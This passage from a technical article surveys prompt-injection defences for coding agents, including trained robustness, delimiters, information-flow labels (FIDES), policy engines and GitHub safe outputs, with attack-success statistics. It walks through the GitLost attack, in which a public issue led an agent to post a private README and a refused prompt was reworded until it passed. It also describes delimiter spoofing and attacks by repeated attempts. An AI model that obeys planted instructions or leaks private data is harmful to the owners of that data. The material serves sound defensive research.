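Dhouib and colleagues found this fault in models trained with two earlier methods. In one example, a user asked an agent to change a password and finish without further help. The original model fetched the verification code through its tools and completed the change, but the trained model stopped and asked the user for the code.

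Their own method, RAISED, aims to keep the model's normal behaviour. The model generates practice tasks, including some that it can finish only by following guidance in a tool result, and then writes attacks to insert into those results. A copy of the model learns to respond to the attacked version as the original responded to the clean one. At each step, training minimizes

D_KL(q ‖ p(· | h′))

Here q is the original model's probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of one) in the clean conversation, and p is the copy's distribution given h′, the same conversation with or without the attack. D_KL measures how much p differs from q.

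The results for Gemma-4-12B show the difference from spotlighting and from SecAlign++, an earlier training method:

| Measure | No defence | Spotlighting | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.5% | 43.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Successful attacks, AgentDyn | 53.4% | 54.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | 84.5% | 80.4% | 77.3% | 83.5% |
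| Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDyn | 61.7% | 61.7% | 45.6% | 60.0% |

Both training methods stopped nearly all the attacks, but with SecAlign++ the agent failed about a quarter of the AgentDyn tasks it could otherwise complete. The attacks were fixed in advance and not adapted to the defended model, so an attacker who can experiment would probably succeed more than 1% of the time.

### How often recent models resist

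McCauley and colleagues, at the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on instructions hidden in tool results. In the coding scenarios, a repository's README file contained the instruction. With no warning about tool results, the models resisted the instructions 63.4% of the time on average. A brief warning to treat the results as untrusted raised this to 69.3%, and a detailed one raised it to 76.2%.

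The averages combine models that differed widely. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both resisted about 31% of the time. With the detailed warning, Grok resisted 88.9% of the time and Nova only 35.2%. Across all warning levels, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every time, while Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4% of the time. A developer therefore has to test a warning on the model that will read it.

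A low failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly, as on a public repository, where they can easily open many issues. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6%, and 100 attempts 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some situations were much harder to attack than others.

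Newer models resist attacks better. In 2026, The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Success rates also depend on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

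These are strong results for coding agents, but a test can stop being informative once models pass it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. OpenAI responded by training an automated attacker to find weaknesses those tests miss.

### Why marked text can still take control

A marker in the prompt is text, so an attacker can try to copy it. An issue could contain a fake closing delimiter, making the rest of the issue appear to be outside the untrusted text. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against plain delimiters and suggest choosing a new random marker for each query. If a marker has k characters, each drawn from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing it. With five characters from a set of 30, that is about 1 in 24 million. Software can also delete a reserved marker character from the untrusted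 text before adding its own markers.

These measures stop exact copies of a boundary, but an approximate imitation may still mislead a model. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, adding formatting that resembled a boundary lowered average resistance from 75.4% to 69.6%. Detailed warnings reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation. They put identical passages under tags for different sources, trained a simple classifier to recognize each tag's effect on the model's internal activity, and then applied it to ordinary conversations. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the classifier identified text written in the style of one source as coming from that source, even when its tags assigned it to another. Style and tags affected the same internal signal, and style usually had the stronger effect.

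This confusion also predicted successful attacks. Of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2% succeeded where the classifier found the least confusion and 70% where it found the most. In 2026, Ye and colleagues showed that outside text imitating a trusted section of the conversation could gain that section's authority, even with models that resisted ordinary injections.

Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. People who could reproduce the tones made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. The `_meta` field gives the agent's software a separate channel for labels. But if the software copies a label into the prompt, the model receives it as text, like the rest of the prompt.

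### Where marking is still useful

A warning takes a few lines of prompt and requires no changes to the tool server. Training takes more work, but the model's developer does it once for everyone who uses the model. Either can reduce how many attacks reach the software's checks, and so how often the user has to judge a suspicious action.

The model's judgement also matters when there is no tool call to check, such as when an issue written by a stranger leads an agent to give its user a false summary. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models resisted instructions to misreport a tool's information only 45.4% of the time on average.

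Labels in the prompt can also help the model plan. Microsoft expects agents given the labels and policies to avoid blocked actions and unnecessary requests for approval. Suppose Ben asks an agent to answer a stranger's Pacman issue and then tell him how many timeouts appear in the payroll logs. If the agent reads the logs first, its context becomes private. Once it also reads the issue, robust declassification blocks the public reply. An agent given the labels and policies can plan to post the reply before reading the logs. It can also skip the profile tool, whose private counts would block the reply in the same way.

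To plan like this, the model has to predict labels before it calls a tool. GitHub's fixed rules for each type of content make this fairly easy. A wrong prediction does little harm, because the software still checks the real labels and the worst result is usually a block or a request for approval. But being able to predict labels could also lead a model to use a route that the software doesn't check, such as a shell command.

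## Tracking labels through the agent's conversation

The agent's software gives each tool call the context label because it can't determine which parts of the prompt shaped the call. If an agent reads a stranger's issue and then edits a file, the issue may have dictated the edit or had nothing to do with it. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), whether a text materially influenced a model's later decisions is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can always give the right answer.

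A model can ignore the instructions in a text and still be influenced by the text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model acts on data, its later output must reflect that data. For instance, a sample command in a document can affect which command the model writes.

As the agent reads more, the context label can become stricter but never more lenient. The model can't clear the label by judging its own output trustworthy, because an attacker's text may have influenced that judgment. Only a procedure outside the model can clear it.

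### A session in GitHub Copilot CLI

GitHub and Microsoft added experimental label tracking to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Users turn the tracking on by starting the agent with `FIDES_IFC=true`. The software then keeps one context label for the session, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to every tool call.

Suppose Ben asks the agent to look up how the private payroll code handles timeouts and then answer a stranger's question on the public Pacman project:

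| Step | Label of the new content | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ben makes his request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The agent reads a payroll file | Trusted, private | Trusted, private |
| The agent reads the stranger's issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, private |

When the agent tries to post its answer, the call carries the label "untrusted, private". This breaks the policy for public comments, so the software shows Ben a warning.

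Microsoft said in an announcement from about June 2026 that the mode enforces policies only for selected tools from the GitHub MCP server and doesn't yet support other MCP servers. This appears to be the latest public account of the mode, so the mode is best treated as a prototype.

### Label creep

Ben's session stays untrusted and private until it ends. Robust declassification blocks every public write, and the integrity policy blocks every consequential change, even if the action has nothing to do with the payroll file or the issue. This problem is called label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) describes it as sensitive information making the output of every operation it contributes to sensitive too. Christodorescu and colleagues call it label explosion and note that labels lose their purpose once everything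 carries all of them.

With the GitHub MCP server's labels, a coding agent can reach the strictest possible label in two calls, by fetching the user's profile and then opening one public source file.

Starting a new session resets the label, but the agent also loses everything it has learned.

### How FIDES keeps text out of the context

FIDES, Microsoft's experimental agent, reduces label creep by keeping restricted text away from the model that plans the work. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern of 2023, in which one model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. In the design by Costa and colleagues, the software handles a tool result as follows:

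1. It compares the label of each part of the result with the context label. Parts that wouldn't make the context stricter go into the conversation as usual.
2. It stores every other part in a variable, together with its label, and shows the main model only the variable's name. The context label stays the same.
3. The main model can use the name as an argument in a tool call. The software inserts the stored text and checks the call against the policy.
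4. The main model can also send the quarantined model a question about the variable. The software stores the answer in a new variable.
5. If the main model has to see a variable's contents, it can inspect the variable. The software then adds the text to the conversation and joins its label to the context label.

Suppose Ben asks the agent to post a copy of a Pacman issue in the payroll repository. The main model fetches the issue, receives a name such as `#issue.body#` and passes that name to the tool that posts comments. The model decides to post without reading the stranger's text, so the decision is trusted even though the text isn't. The copy still contains any instructions that were in the issue, and these could influence an agent that reads it later.

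FIDES can hide only part of a result if the parts have their own labels. But the GitHub MCP server gives each result a single label, so FIDES would have to hide the whole issue, including its number and author.

In FIDES's published design, ordinary software enforces the policy by comparing the labels before each call. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) objects that the language model performs all of the enforcement, so an attacker could confuse it, but this doesn't match the design. The model only chooses when to inspect a variable. A poor choice can make the context untrusted and get useful actions blocked, but it doesn't bypass the check.

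### Asking whether an issue is a bug or a feature

The main model often needs information from untrusted text to choose its next step. FIDES makes this less risky by restricting the form of the quarantined model's answer. It enforces this form with constrained decoding, in which the software running the model rules out any word that doesn't fit.

Suppose an agent sorts new issues on the Pacman project. It runs the test suite for bug reports and adds feature requests to a list. The software puts a stranger's issue in a variable, and the main model calls the quarantined model to classify it as "bug" or "feature". The main model then inspects the answer and chooses the matching action.

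The answer is still untrusted, because the stranger's text influenced it. FIDES therefore adds the type of answer to the label. Types have an order based on how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A developer can allow a limited form of endorsement by writing a policy that accepts an untrusted choice from a short list but rejects untrusted free text.

A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits of information, so a choice between "bug" and "feature" carries at most one bit. The attacker can make the quarantined model give the wrong answer, but can't add a third option, name a file to open or pass any text to the main model. In this example, the worst result is an unnecessary test run or a bug on the wrong list. Any user could cause either by writing a misleading report.

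The bit matters more if the actions it triggers are riskier. If "bug" also started an agent that edits code, a stranger could decide when that agent runs. The stranger's influence also grows with each question. Twenty yes/no questions about one issue have about a million possible combinations of answers, enough to encode a short instruction if the main model reads all the answers together.

Some tasks don't require the main model to see the answer. If the agent only has to mark each issue as a bug or a feature, it can pass the variable straight to the tool that adds issue labels.

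### How well FIDES works

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data contained. They divide these tasks further by whether a quarantined model has to process the text. The table gives the share of each kind in the four parts of the AgentDojo benchmark, with a comparable repository task for each:

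| Kind of task | Repository equivalent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, no reading needed | Copy an issue to another repository | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent, with a quarantined model | Send a maintainer a summary of an issue | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | Fix the bug described in an issue | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

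FIDES should be able to complete all the data-independent tasks without making the context untrusted. Data-dependent tasks are harder because the main model has to learn something from the data. Much of a coding agent's work is data-dependent. For example, the model can't learn how to reproduce a crash from a one-bit answer.

The evaluation covered 97 user tasks, and the security tests paired each task with every attack for its part of the benchmark. In these tests, the attacker knew the agent's tools. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against the basic agent. None succeeded against a stricter version that never let any model read the variables. Hiding text therefore stopped most attacks by itself, but FIDES needed the checks when the main model inspected hostile text.

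The researchers did not count attacks that only changed the wording of an answer, for example by inserting praise for a travel destination. FIDES isn't designed to prevent such attacks. The tested version lacked constrained decoding, so the results don't measure how well restricted answers work.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Model and agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
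|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic agent without checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, basic agent without checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, basic agent with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Label creep can sharply reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. On the Slack tasks, adding checks to the basic agent cut GPT-4o's completion rate from 93% to 20%. FIDES recovered part of the loss, beating the basic agent with checks by an average of 8 percentage points across the four parts with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. It still completed far fewer tasks than an agent without checks (61% compared with 84%, both with o1).

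Travel was the exception. Many travel tools could run in an untrusted context as long as they revealed nothing private, so the checks hardly affected the basic agent. FIDES did worse because the models, GPT-4o especially, had trouble using variables.

Some of the failures were intentional blocks. Several banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is the behaviour a prompt injection is meant to cause. The same block would stop a coding agent from following the set-up steps in a public project's README.

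Hiding text can also cause mistakes. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, so GPT-4o judged the transactions by their amounts and changed the password without reading the descriptions. The password change didn't break any policy, because the context was still trusted.

Kolluri and colleagues later measured how often agents could finish AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for approval. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES but gives the main model the labels and policies. It also has to justify inspecting a variable before doing so. With the reasoning model o3-mini, the results were:

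| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with label tracking | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, when people could approve actions, FIDES completed slightly more tasks than Prudentia (75.7% against 73.2%) but needed 36.8 approvals in total, compared with 19.2 for Prudentia.

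The same researchers used WASP, a benchmark with simulated websites, to test attacks placed in GitLab issues. These diverted the basic agent in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. Prudentia resisted all of them without asking for approval. But the benchmark's user tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read the hostile text. Fixing a bug described in an issue would be a much harder test, because the agent would have to read the issue to do the task.

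### The version in Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that developers could use FIDES in Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES has been an experimental part of the framework's main Python package since version 1.3.0.

Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts GitHub issues and can read files, write files and post comments. A stranger's issue leads it to open `.env`, a file that often contains passwords and keys, and to post the contents publicly. The software lets the agent read the file and then marks the context as private. It blocks the comment because the comment tool accepts only public content. If the issue had led the agent to overwrite a configuration file, the software would have blocked that too, because the write tool doesn't accept an untrusted context. Developers can have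 the software ask a person for approval instead of blocking the action.

In this example the main model reads the hostile issue, and only the checks stop the attack. By default, the framework hides untrusted results in variables and has a quarantined model process them. This adds another layer of protection but requires an extra model call. The main model then works from summaries, which could leave out a detail of an error message that it needs to fix a bug.

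The release has several limitations:

- The framework treats content from a tool without labels as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads issues, attacks through that tool can pass the checks. Microsoft has asked developers whether "untrusted" would be a better default.
- Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the text. Microsoft is considering limiting labels to particular messages or relaxing them when the software compacts the conversation. Relaxing a label is safe only if the summary, too, is free of the text's influence.
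- The quarantined model can answer only one question at a time and can't ask for more information. Its answers are always untrusted. Microsoft's other announcement presents answers of restricted form as a future direction.

### Proposals for more precise tracking

FIDES controls what enters the context, but it can't trace influence within it. After the main model inspects one untrusted issue, FIDES treats every later call as untrusted, even if the issue didn't affect it. Christodorescu and colleagues consider precise tracking through a language model an open problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same criticism and suggests several lines of research.

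One option is to replace fixed labels with graded ones that estimate how much information each source contributed to an output. An edit might then be labelled as based mostly on a maintainer's file and only slightly on a stranger's issue. A safe threshold is hard to choose because even a small influence can select a harmful action. FIDES's restricted answers also limit the amount of information, but they set a firm maximum instead of relying on an estimate.

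Software could also test a source's influence by removing it and running the model again. If the agent proposes the same edit without the stranger's issue, the issue probably didn't cause it. Costa and colleagues describe a related method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which finds a smaller set of messages that produces a similar response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response can have a more lenient label because the model didn't see the other messages. An attacker might still influence which messages the method keeps, and every test takes extra computation.

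Researchers might eventually be able to trace the flow of information inside the model. For now, *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flow into each tool call and keeps only their labels. With an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50% of the unnecessary labels. Its miss rate was 3.9% of episodes, within the preset limit of 5%.

None of the 34 attack calls in the test passed an integrity policy like the one in FIDES. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the calls were independent, a true failure rate of 8% would still produce no failures in about 1 in 17 such tests. An attacker could also look for text that influences the model without being detected. Sightline accepts some errors to make labels less restrictive, so it can't give the same guarantee as a conservative join.

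### Dividing the work between agents

Developers can limit label creep by giving separate tasks to separate agents, as Zhou and colleagues do with their sealed sub-tasks. This doesn't require tracing influence inside a model. Unlike a quarantined model, each sub-agent can still use tools, within the limits set by its label. For example, it could read a stranger's issue and then search the public code for the function the issue mentions, while the main agent's context stays trusted.

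They tested this design on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. All four models resisted the benchmark's ordinary attacks even without policies. They then simulated a worst case by making the sub-agents follow the attacker's instructions. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. The agents completed 40% to 48% of the user's tasks with policies, compared with 67% to 76% without them.

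Gregory and colleagues simulated groups of agents working on random tasks, without using a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Using more agents reduced this share because each agent had its own context. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced it further.

Direct links between agents worked best. When agents sent everything through a coordinator, the coordinator picked up every label and spread it. In a 20-call task with four sensitive calls, about 5 percentage points more of the calls became sensitive with a coordinator than with direct links. But direct links are harder to monitor, since a fully connected group of 5 agents has 10 links and a group of 20 has 190.

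Even in the best arrangement, labels still spread because some steps needed the results of sensitive steps. Gregory and colleagues conclude that developers also need safe ways to declassify data. They assume in their simulation that a coordinator reads every message it forwards. A coordinator that handled only sealed results, as in Zhou and colleagues' design, should pick up fewer labels.

### Signed provenance

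Better evidence of where text came from could keep some unnecessary labels out of the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or a signed code change from an authenticated maintainer, might justify a less restrictive label. This could help with public repositories, where the GitHub MCP server labels every file untrusted regardless of who wrote it. An agent could then work on a maintainer's signed code without making its context untrusted.

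A signature shows who signed the text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is safe. A maintainer can overlook hidden instructions when signing a change, just as when merging one. An attacker who stole the maintainer's signing key could also produce valid signatures. The project would therefore need a policy on which signatures to trust and for what purposes, and the software would still have to check the agent's actions.

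## Checking labels before the agent writes or publishes

When the model requests a tool call, a program called the policy engine decides whether the agent's software should carry it out. The engine uses three pieces of information:

- **The context label**, which covers everything the model has read so far.
- **The argument labels**, which matter when the software inserts text that the model has not read.
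- **The destination**, meaning who can read the place where the text will appear.

The engine returns one of three decisions: allow, ask or deny. "Ask" holds the call until a person approves it.

The engine doesn't use the model to make this decision, because the model may already be following an attacker's instructions when it requests the call. Text in a stranger's issue can lead the model to try to post a comment, but it can't change the issue's label. Microsoft therefore calls the check deterministic, meaning that calls with the same labels and destination get the same decision however the attacker words the issue. The drawback is that the engine also blocks harmless comments if the labels rule them out.

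In Microsoft's prototype, a tool server can supply a policy with each tool it lists. The policies are written in Rego, a language for access rules. Microsoft added one function to Rego that finds the label that applies to an argument, and another that calls a read-only tool on the server to look up facts such as the members of a chat channel. The second function is necessary because a label records who may read a text, but not who will see it at its destination.

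### Microsoft's sample policy

Microsoft's sample policy governs a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel, and it implements robust declassification. It starts by working out who would see the message without being entitled to:

missing = channel members − people allowed to read the message

It then tries four branches in order and stops at the first whose condition holds:

| Branch | Condition | Decision |
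|---|---|---|
| 1 | The context is trusted | Allow |
| 2 | `missing` is empty | Allow |
| 3 | `missing` contains zero or more people | Ask, listing their account IDs |
| 4 | None of the above | Deny |

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are allowed to read the message, and the channel's members are Ben, Chloe and Dev. In a trusted context, branch 1 allows the message and Dev sees it. In an untrusted context, `missing` contains Dev, so branch 3 asks for approval. If Dev leaves the channel, branch 2 allows the message.

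A set can't have fewer than zero members, so branch 3 applies to every case that reaches it with a value for `missing`. The policy can return "deny" only if the software can't calculate `missing`, so in practice it returns either "allow" or "ask".

A failed lookup could be more serious. If it returns an empty list of members, `missing` is also empty and branch 2 allows the message. Microsoft doesn't specify what the lookup returns when it fails, but an empty list is a realistic possibility, since this happened in GitHub's lockdown mode, where it hid too much instead of releasing too much. Rego makes the mistake easy because a set built from a missing value is normally empty. By contrast, if the message's label is missing, nobody counts as a permitted reader, so the policy requires approval in an untrusted context.

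A version for comments on GitHub repositories should handle the failed lookup explicitly. It also has to handle the words "public" and "private", which GitHub's server sends in place of a list of readers:

```
if the context is trusted:                     allow
if the text is public:                         allow
if the software can't find out who can read
   both the text and the repository:           ask
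extra = readers of the repository − readers of the text
if extra is empty:                             allow
otherwise:                                     ask, naming the extra readers
```

Suppose Ben's agent reads a stranger's Pacman issue and then a payroll file, which makes its context untrusted and private, and drafts a comment based on both. The policy allows the agent to post the comment in the payroll repository. It requires confirmation before the agent posts in the billing repository, because Dev can read billing but not payroll, or in the public Pacman repository, because anyone could read the comment there.

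### The decisions under each policy

The next table applies the integrity policy, the confidentiality policy and robust declassification to public and private destinations. It assumes that the text carries the context label, and that a private destination has the same readers as any private data in the context. A developer can configure the software to ask for approval instead wherever the table has "block".

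| Context label | Destination | Integrity policy | Confidentiality policy | Robust declassification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | Public | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted, public | Private | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted, private | Public | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Trusted, private | Private | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Untrusted, public | Public | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Untrusted, public | Private | Block | Allow | Allow |
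| Untrusted, private | Public | Block | Block | Block |
| Untrusted, private | Private | Block | Allow | Allow |

If the private destination has readers who may not see the private data, the decisions are the same as for a public destination.

Robust declassification blocks only one of the eight combinations, but it lets a trusted session publish private data by mistake. Suppose Ben asks an agent to find out why payroll's timeouts fail and to report the related bug to the Pacman project. The agent reads only payroll's source files, which GitHub's server labels trusted. It then pastes the failing function and a table of salary bands from the same file into a public Pacman issue. No attacker was involved, and Ben never asked for payroll code in the report. The sample policy's first branch allows the post without comparing readers.

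Microsoft's announcement has an example of preventing such accidents, but the sample policy doesn't guarantee that result. In the example, an agent answers emails for Alex. Priya's email previews the quarterly sales, and another email comes from Marco, who isn't allowed to know the figures yet. Only Alex may read a reply based on both emails, so the agent must not send it to Marco on its own. But the sample policy prevents this only if at least one of the emails is untrusted. If both are trusted, branch 1 lets the agent send Marco the figures. To prevent accidents, the policy would have to require the user's approval whenever the destination has extra readers, even in a trusted context. The user would then have to approve every intentional release too.

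It isn't clear which of these policies GitHub Copilot CLI applies. Microsoft describes them only as "sensible policies" for selected GitHub tools. In its coding example, the agent can work without interruption as long as it uses only public repositories. Issues in those repositories are untrusted, so the integrity policy can't be governing comments. The example fits both of the other policies, which differ when the context is trusted and private, as in Ben's accident.

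### Safe outputs in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows restricts writing in a different way, with a system called safe outputs. The agent runs with read-only permissions. When it tries to post a comment, the software saves the proposed comment in a file instead. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes what happens after the agent finishes:

1. The software removes recognizable secrets, such as access tokens, from the saved output.
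2. A second AI agent, which can't write to the repository, looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. If it finds a threat, the workflow stops.
3. A separate job with permission for that kind of write checks the format and posts the comment.

Each workflow lists the kinds of writes it permits and can limit the number of writes. If a workflow permits only comments, the agent can't use safe outputs to push code or delete a branch, even if an attacker completely controls the agent.

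But a permitted comment can still contain private data, because its body is free text. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warned in March that an agent under an attacker's control could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. The first step can find a token by its format, but a sentence from a private README has no distinctive format. The second agent sees the saved output and the workflow's original prompt, but not the repositories, so it may be unable to tell that the sentence is private. Its verdict also depends on a model's judgement, which an attacker can try to influence.

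### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, Sasi Levi, research lead at Noma Security, published GitLost, an attack on this system. Agentic Workflows had been in public preview since 11 June (GitHub, 2026).

Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack on a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the organization, including private ones.

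Workflows do not have that access by default. The permissions in the workflow file covered only the workflow's own repository. According to GitHub, a workflow needs a personal access token with access to the other repositories before it can read them. The set-up was otherwise restrictive. MCP Directory's *GitLost*, which examined the published configuration, found that the GitHub MCP server was in read-only mode and that the workflow could write only a comment.

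The data took this path:

1. The attacker opened an issue in the public repository `poc`. It looked like a routine request from a sales executive.
2. The assignment of the issue started the workflow.
3. The agent followed the issue's instructions and fetched the README files of `poc` and of a private repository, `testlocal`.
4. The agent proposed a reply containing both files, and safe outputs posted it on the public issue, where anyone could read it.

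A stranger can open an issue but normally can't assign it. Levi says an automation assigned the issue in the attack, while MCP Directory reports that the researchers assigned it themselves. By default, only people with write access or higher can trigger a workflow, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. That rule presumably applies to whoever assigns the issue, not its author, so a maintainer who assigns a stranger's issue would satisfy it. Levi reports that the attack also worked with other triggers.

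Levi's attack was refused at first, and Levi tried variations until a small change in wording worked. Accounts differ on what refused it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) says the refusal came from GitHub Copilot's guardrails, while MCP Directory says it came from the second agent, which checks saved output. The configuration that MCP Directory reproduces names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. If that is right, the attack succeeded against a model that had resisted every injection in the tests by McCauley and colleagues. Those tests used a fixed set of attacks, whereas Levi could keep adjusting one.

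Noma ran the demonstration on its own repositories, and the private README contained only a couple of lines. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds or how many organizations have a similar workflow.

### What would have stopped GitLost

If the agent had requested the stranger's issue through the gateway, the default integrity floor for public repositories would have withheld it. But Agentic Workflows can also pass an issue's text to the agent when the workflow starts, which probably bypasses the floor. The software first removes control characters, markup and links to unapproved sites from the text, but this wouldn't have stopped the attack, which used ordinary sentences. A high floor is also unsuitable for a workflow meant to answer strangers, because it would withhold their issues.

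A confidentiality check would have stopped the comment however the issue was worded. After the agent read the issue, its context was untrusted and public. Reading the private README made the context untrusted and private, so both the confidentiality policy and robust declassification would have blocked a public comment. Either policy would still have let the agent answer ordinary issues. The integrity policy would also have blocked the leak, but it would have blocked every other reply to a stranger too.

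The published configuration did include the gateway's confidentiality setting, which lists the confidentiality tags that a write channel accepts. In this workflow the list was `*`, which accepts everything. GitHub's *MCP Gateway* recommends that value for agents that may read all repositories. For an agent limited to one private repository, it recommends accepting that repository's tag. In both cases the channel accepts whatever the agent was allowed to read, whether or not the comment will be public.

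A narrower token would have been the simplest remedy. With a token limited to `poc`, the request for the private README would have failed, and the model would have had nothing private to leak. The gateway's own list of permitted repositories can impose the same limit on a broad token. Neither restriction would have hindered the agent here, because answering questions about a public project didn't require private files. Some tasks require both public and private content, such as checking whether a private branch already fixes a publicly reported bug. For those, a confidentiality check is the better defence, because the agent can read the private branch while the software still controls what the agent publishes.

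SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma recommends minimal permissions, restrictions on what agents can post publicly, and cleaning user input. Cleaning the input would do little against an attack in plain English.

### A flaw or a misconfiguration

Several developers commented on Noma's demonstration issue, objecting that the researchers had created the broad token and given it to the agent themselves. GitHub's documentation already advised giving workflows access to as few repositories as possible. Expert Insights likewise calls the workflow misconfigured, while SecurityWeek calls GitLost a critical vulnerability.

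*GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* reports Levi's argument that the agent holds credentials for repositories the attacker can't open, and that the attacker needs only a public issue to direct the agent. MCP Directory adds that any proof of concept has to create the conditions it demonstrates, and suspects that many organizations use a similar token.

The objection is correct about the token, so fewer organizations are at risk. But an owner who lets an agent read private code has not agreed to let strangers choose what it publishes. The user made the mistake, but GitHub's software could have caught it by checking that one repository was private and the other public.

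Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing and proposed a note in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added the note or responded to The Register, a technology news site. MCP Directory found no code fix and no entry in the public vulnerability catalogue at the time. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a newsletter from the security vendor Kiteworks, later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation and that Noma still considered the design flawed.

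### From recording confidentiality labels to enforcing them

GitHub acknowledged that the gateway at first tracked confidentiality tags but did not enforce them. The guard policy section in the May 2026 version of the gateway's specification covered only integrity.

The gateway's documentation from July describes two new defaults that change this. The first limits the agent to public repositories if its workflow belongs to one, even if its token can open private repositories. It would have refused the request for `testlocal`. The second, called sink-visibility enforcement, appears to compare the agent's confidentiality tags with the visibility of the place it is writing to. It matters most for a workflow in a private repository, where the first default doesn't apply. An example is an agent that starts in payroll and posts to Pacman.

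The first default restricts what the agent reads, so it also blocks legitimate tasks that combine public and private code. On 12 July, GitHub merged a change that lets workflows opt out. A blanket opt-out turns off both defaults, while a selective one exempts named tool servers from only the second. The software rejects a blanket opt-out in strict mode, which applies tighter rules to the whole workflow.

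The change came six days after Levi's post, but GitHub doesn't link the two. The gateway's specification already defined the settings, so at least some of the work came before the change.

Agentic Workflows became generally available on 28 October, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026). The tool's protections depend on how each workflow is configured. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the read-only defaults and separate write jobs don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs. For example, if a custom job posts the agent's text with its own token, the text may reach the public without passing through safe outputs.

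### Asking a person

An "ask" decision protects the user only if someone reads the prompt. Microsoft argues that requiring approval for every consequential action scales poorly and makes people less vigilant. Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts.

That figure means that most prompts interrupt people for actions they are happy to allow, which gives them little reason to keep reading closely. It doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would accept 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were harmful.

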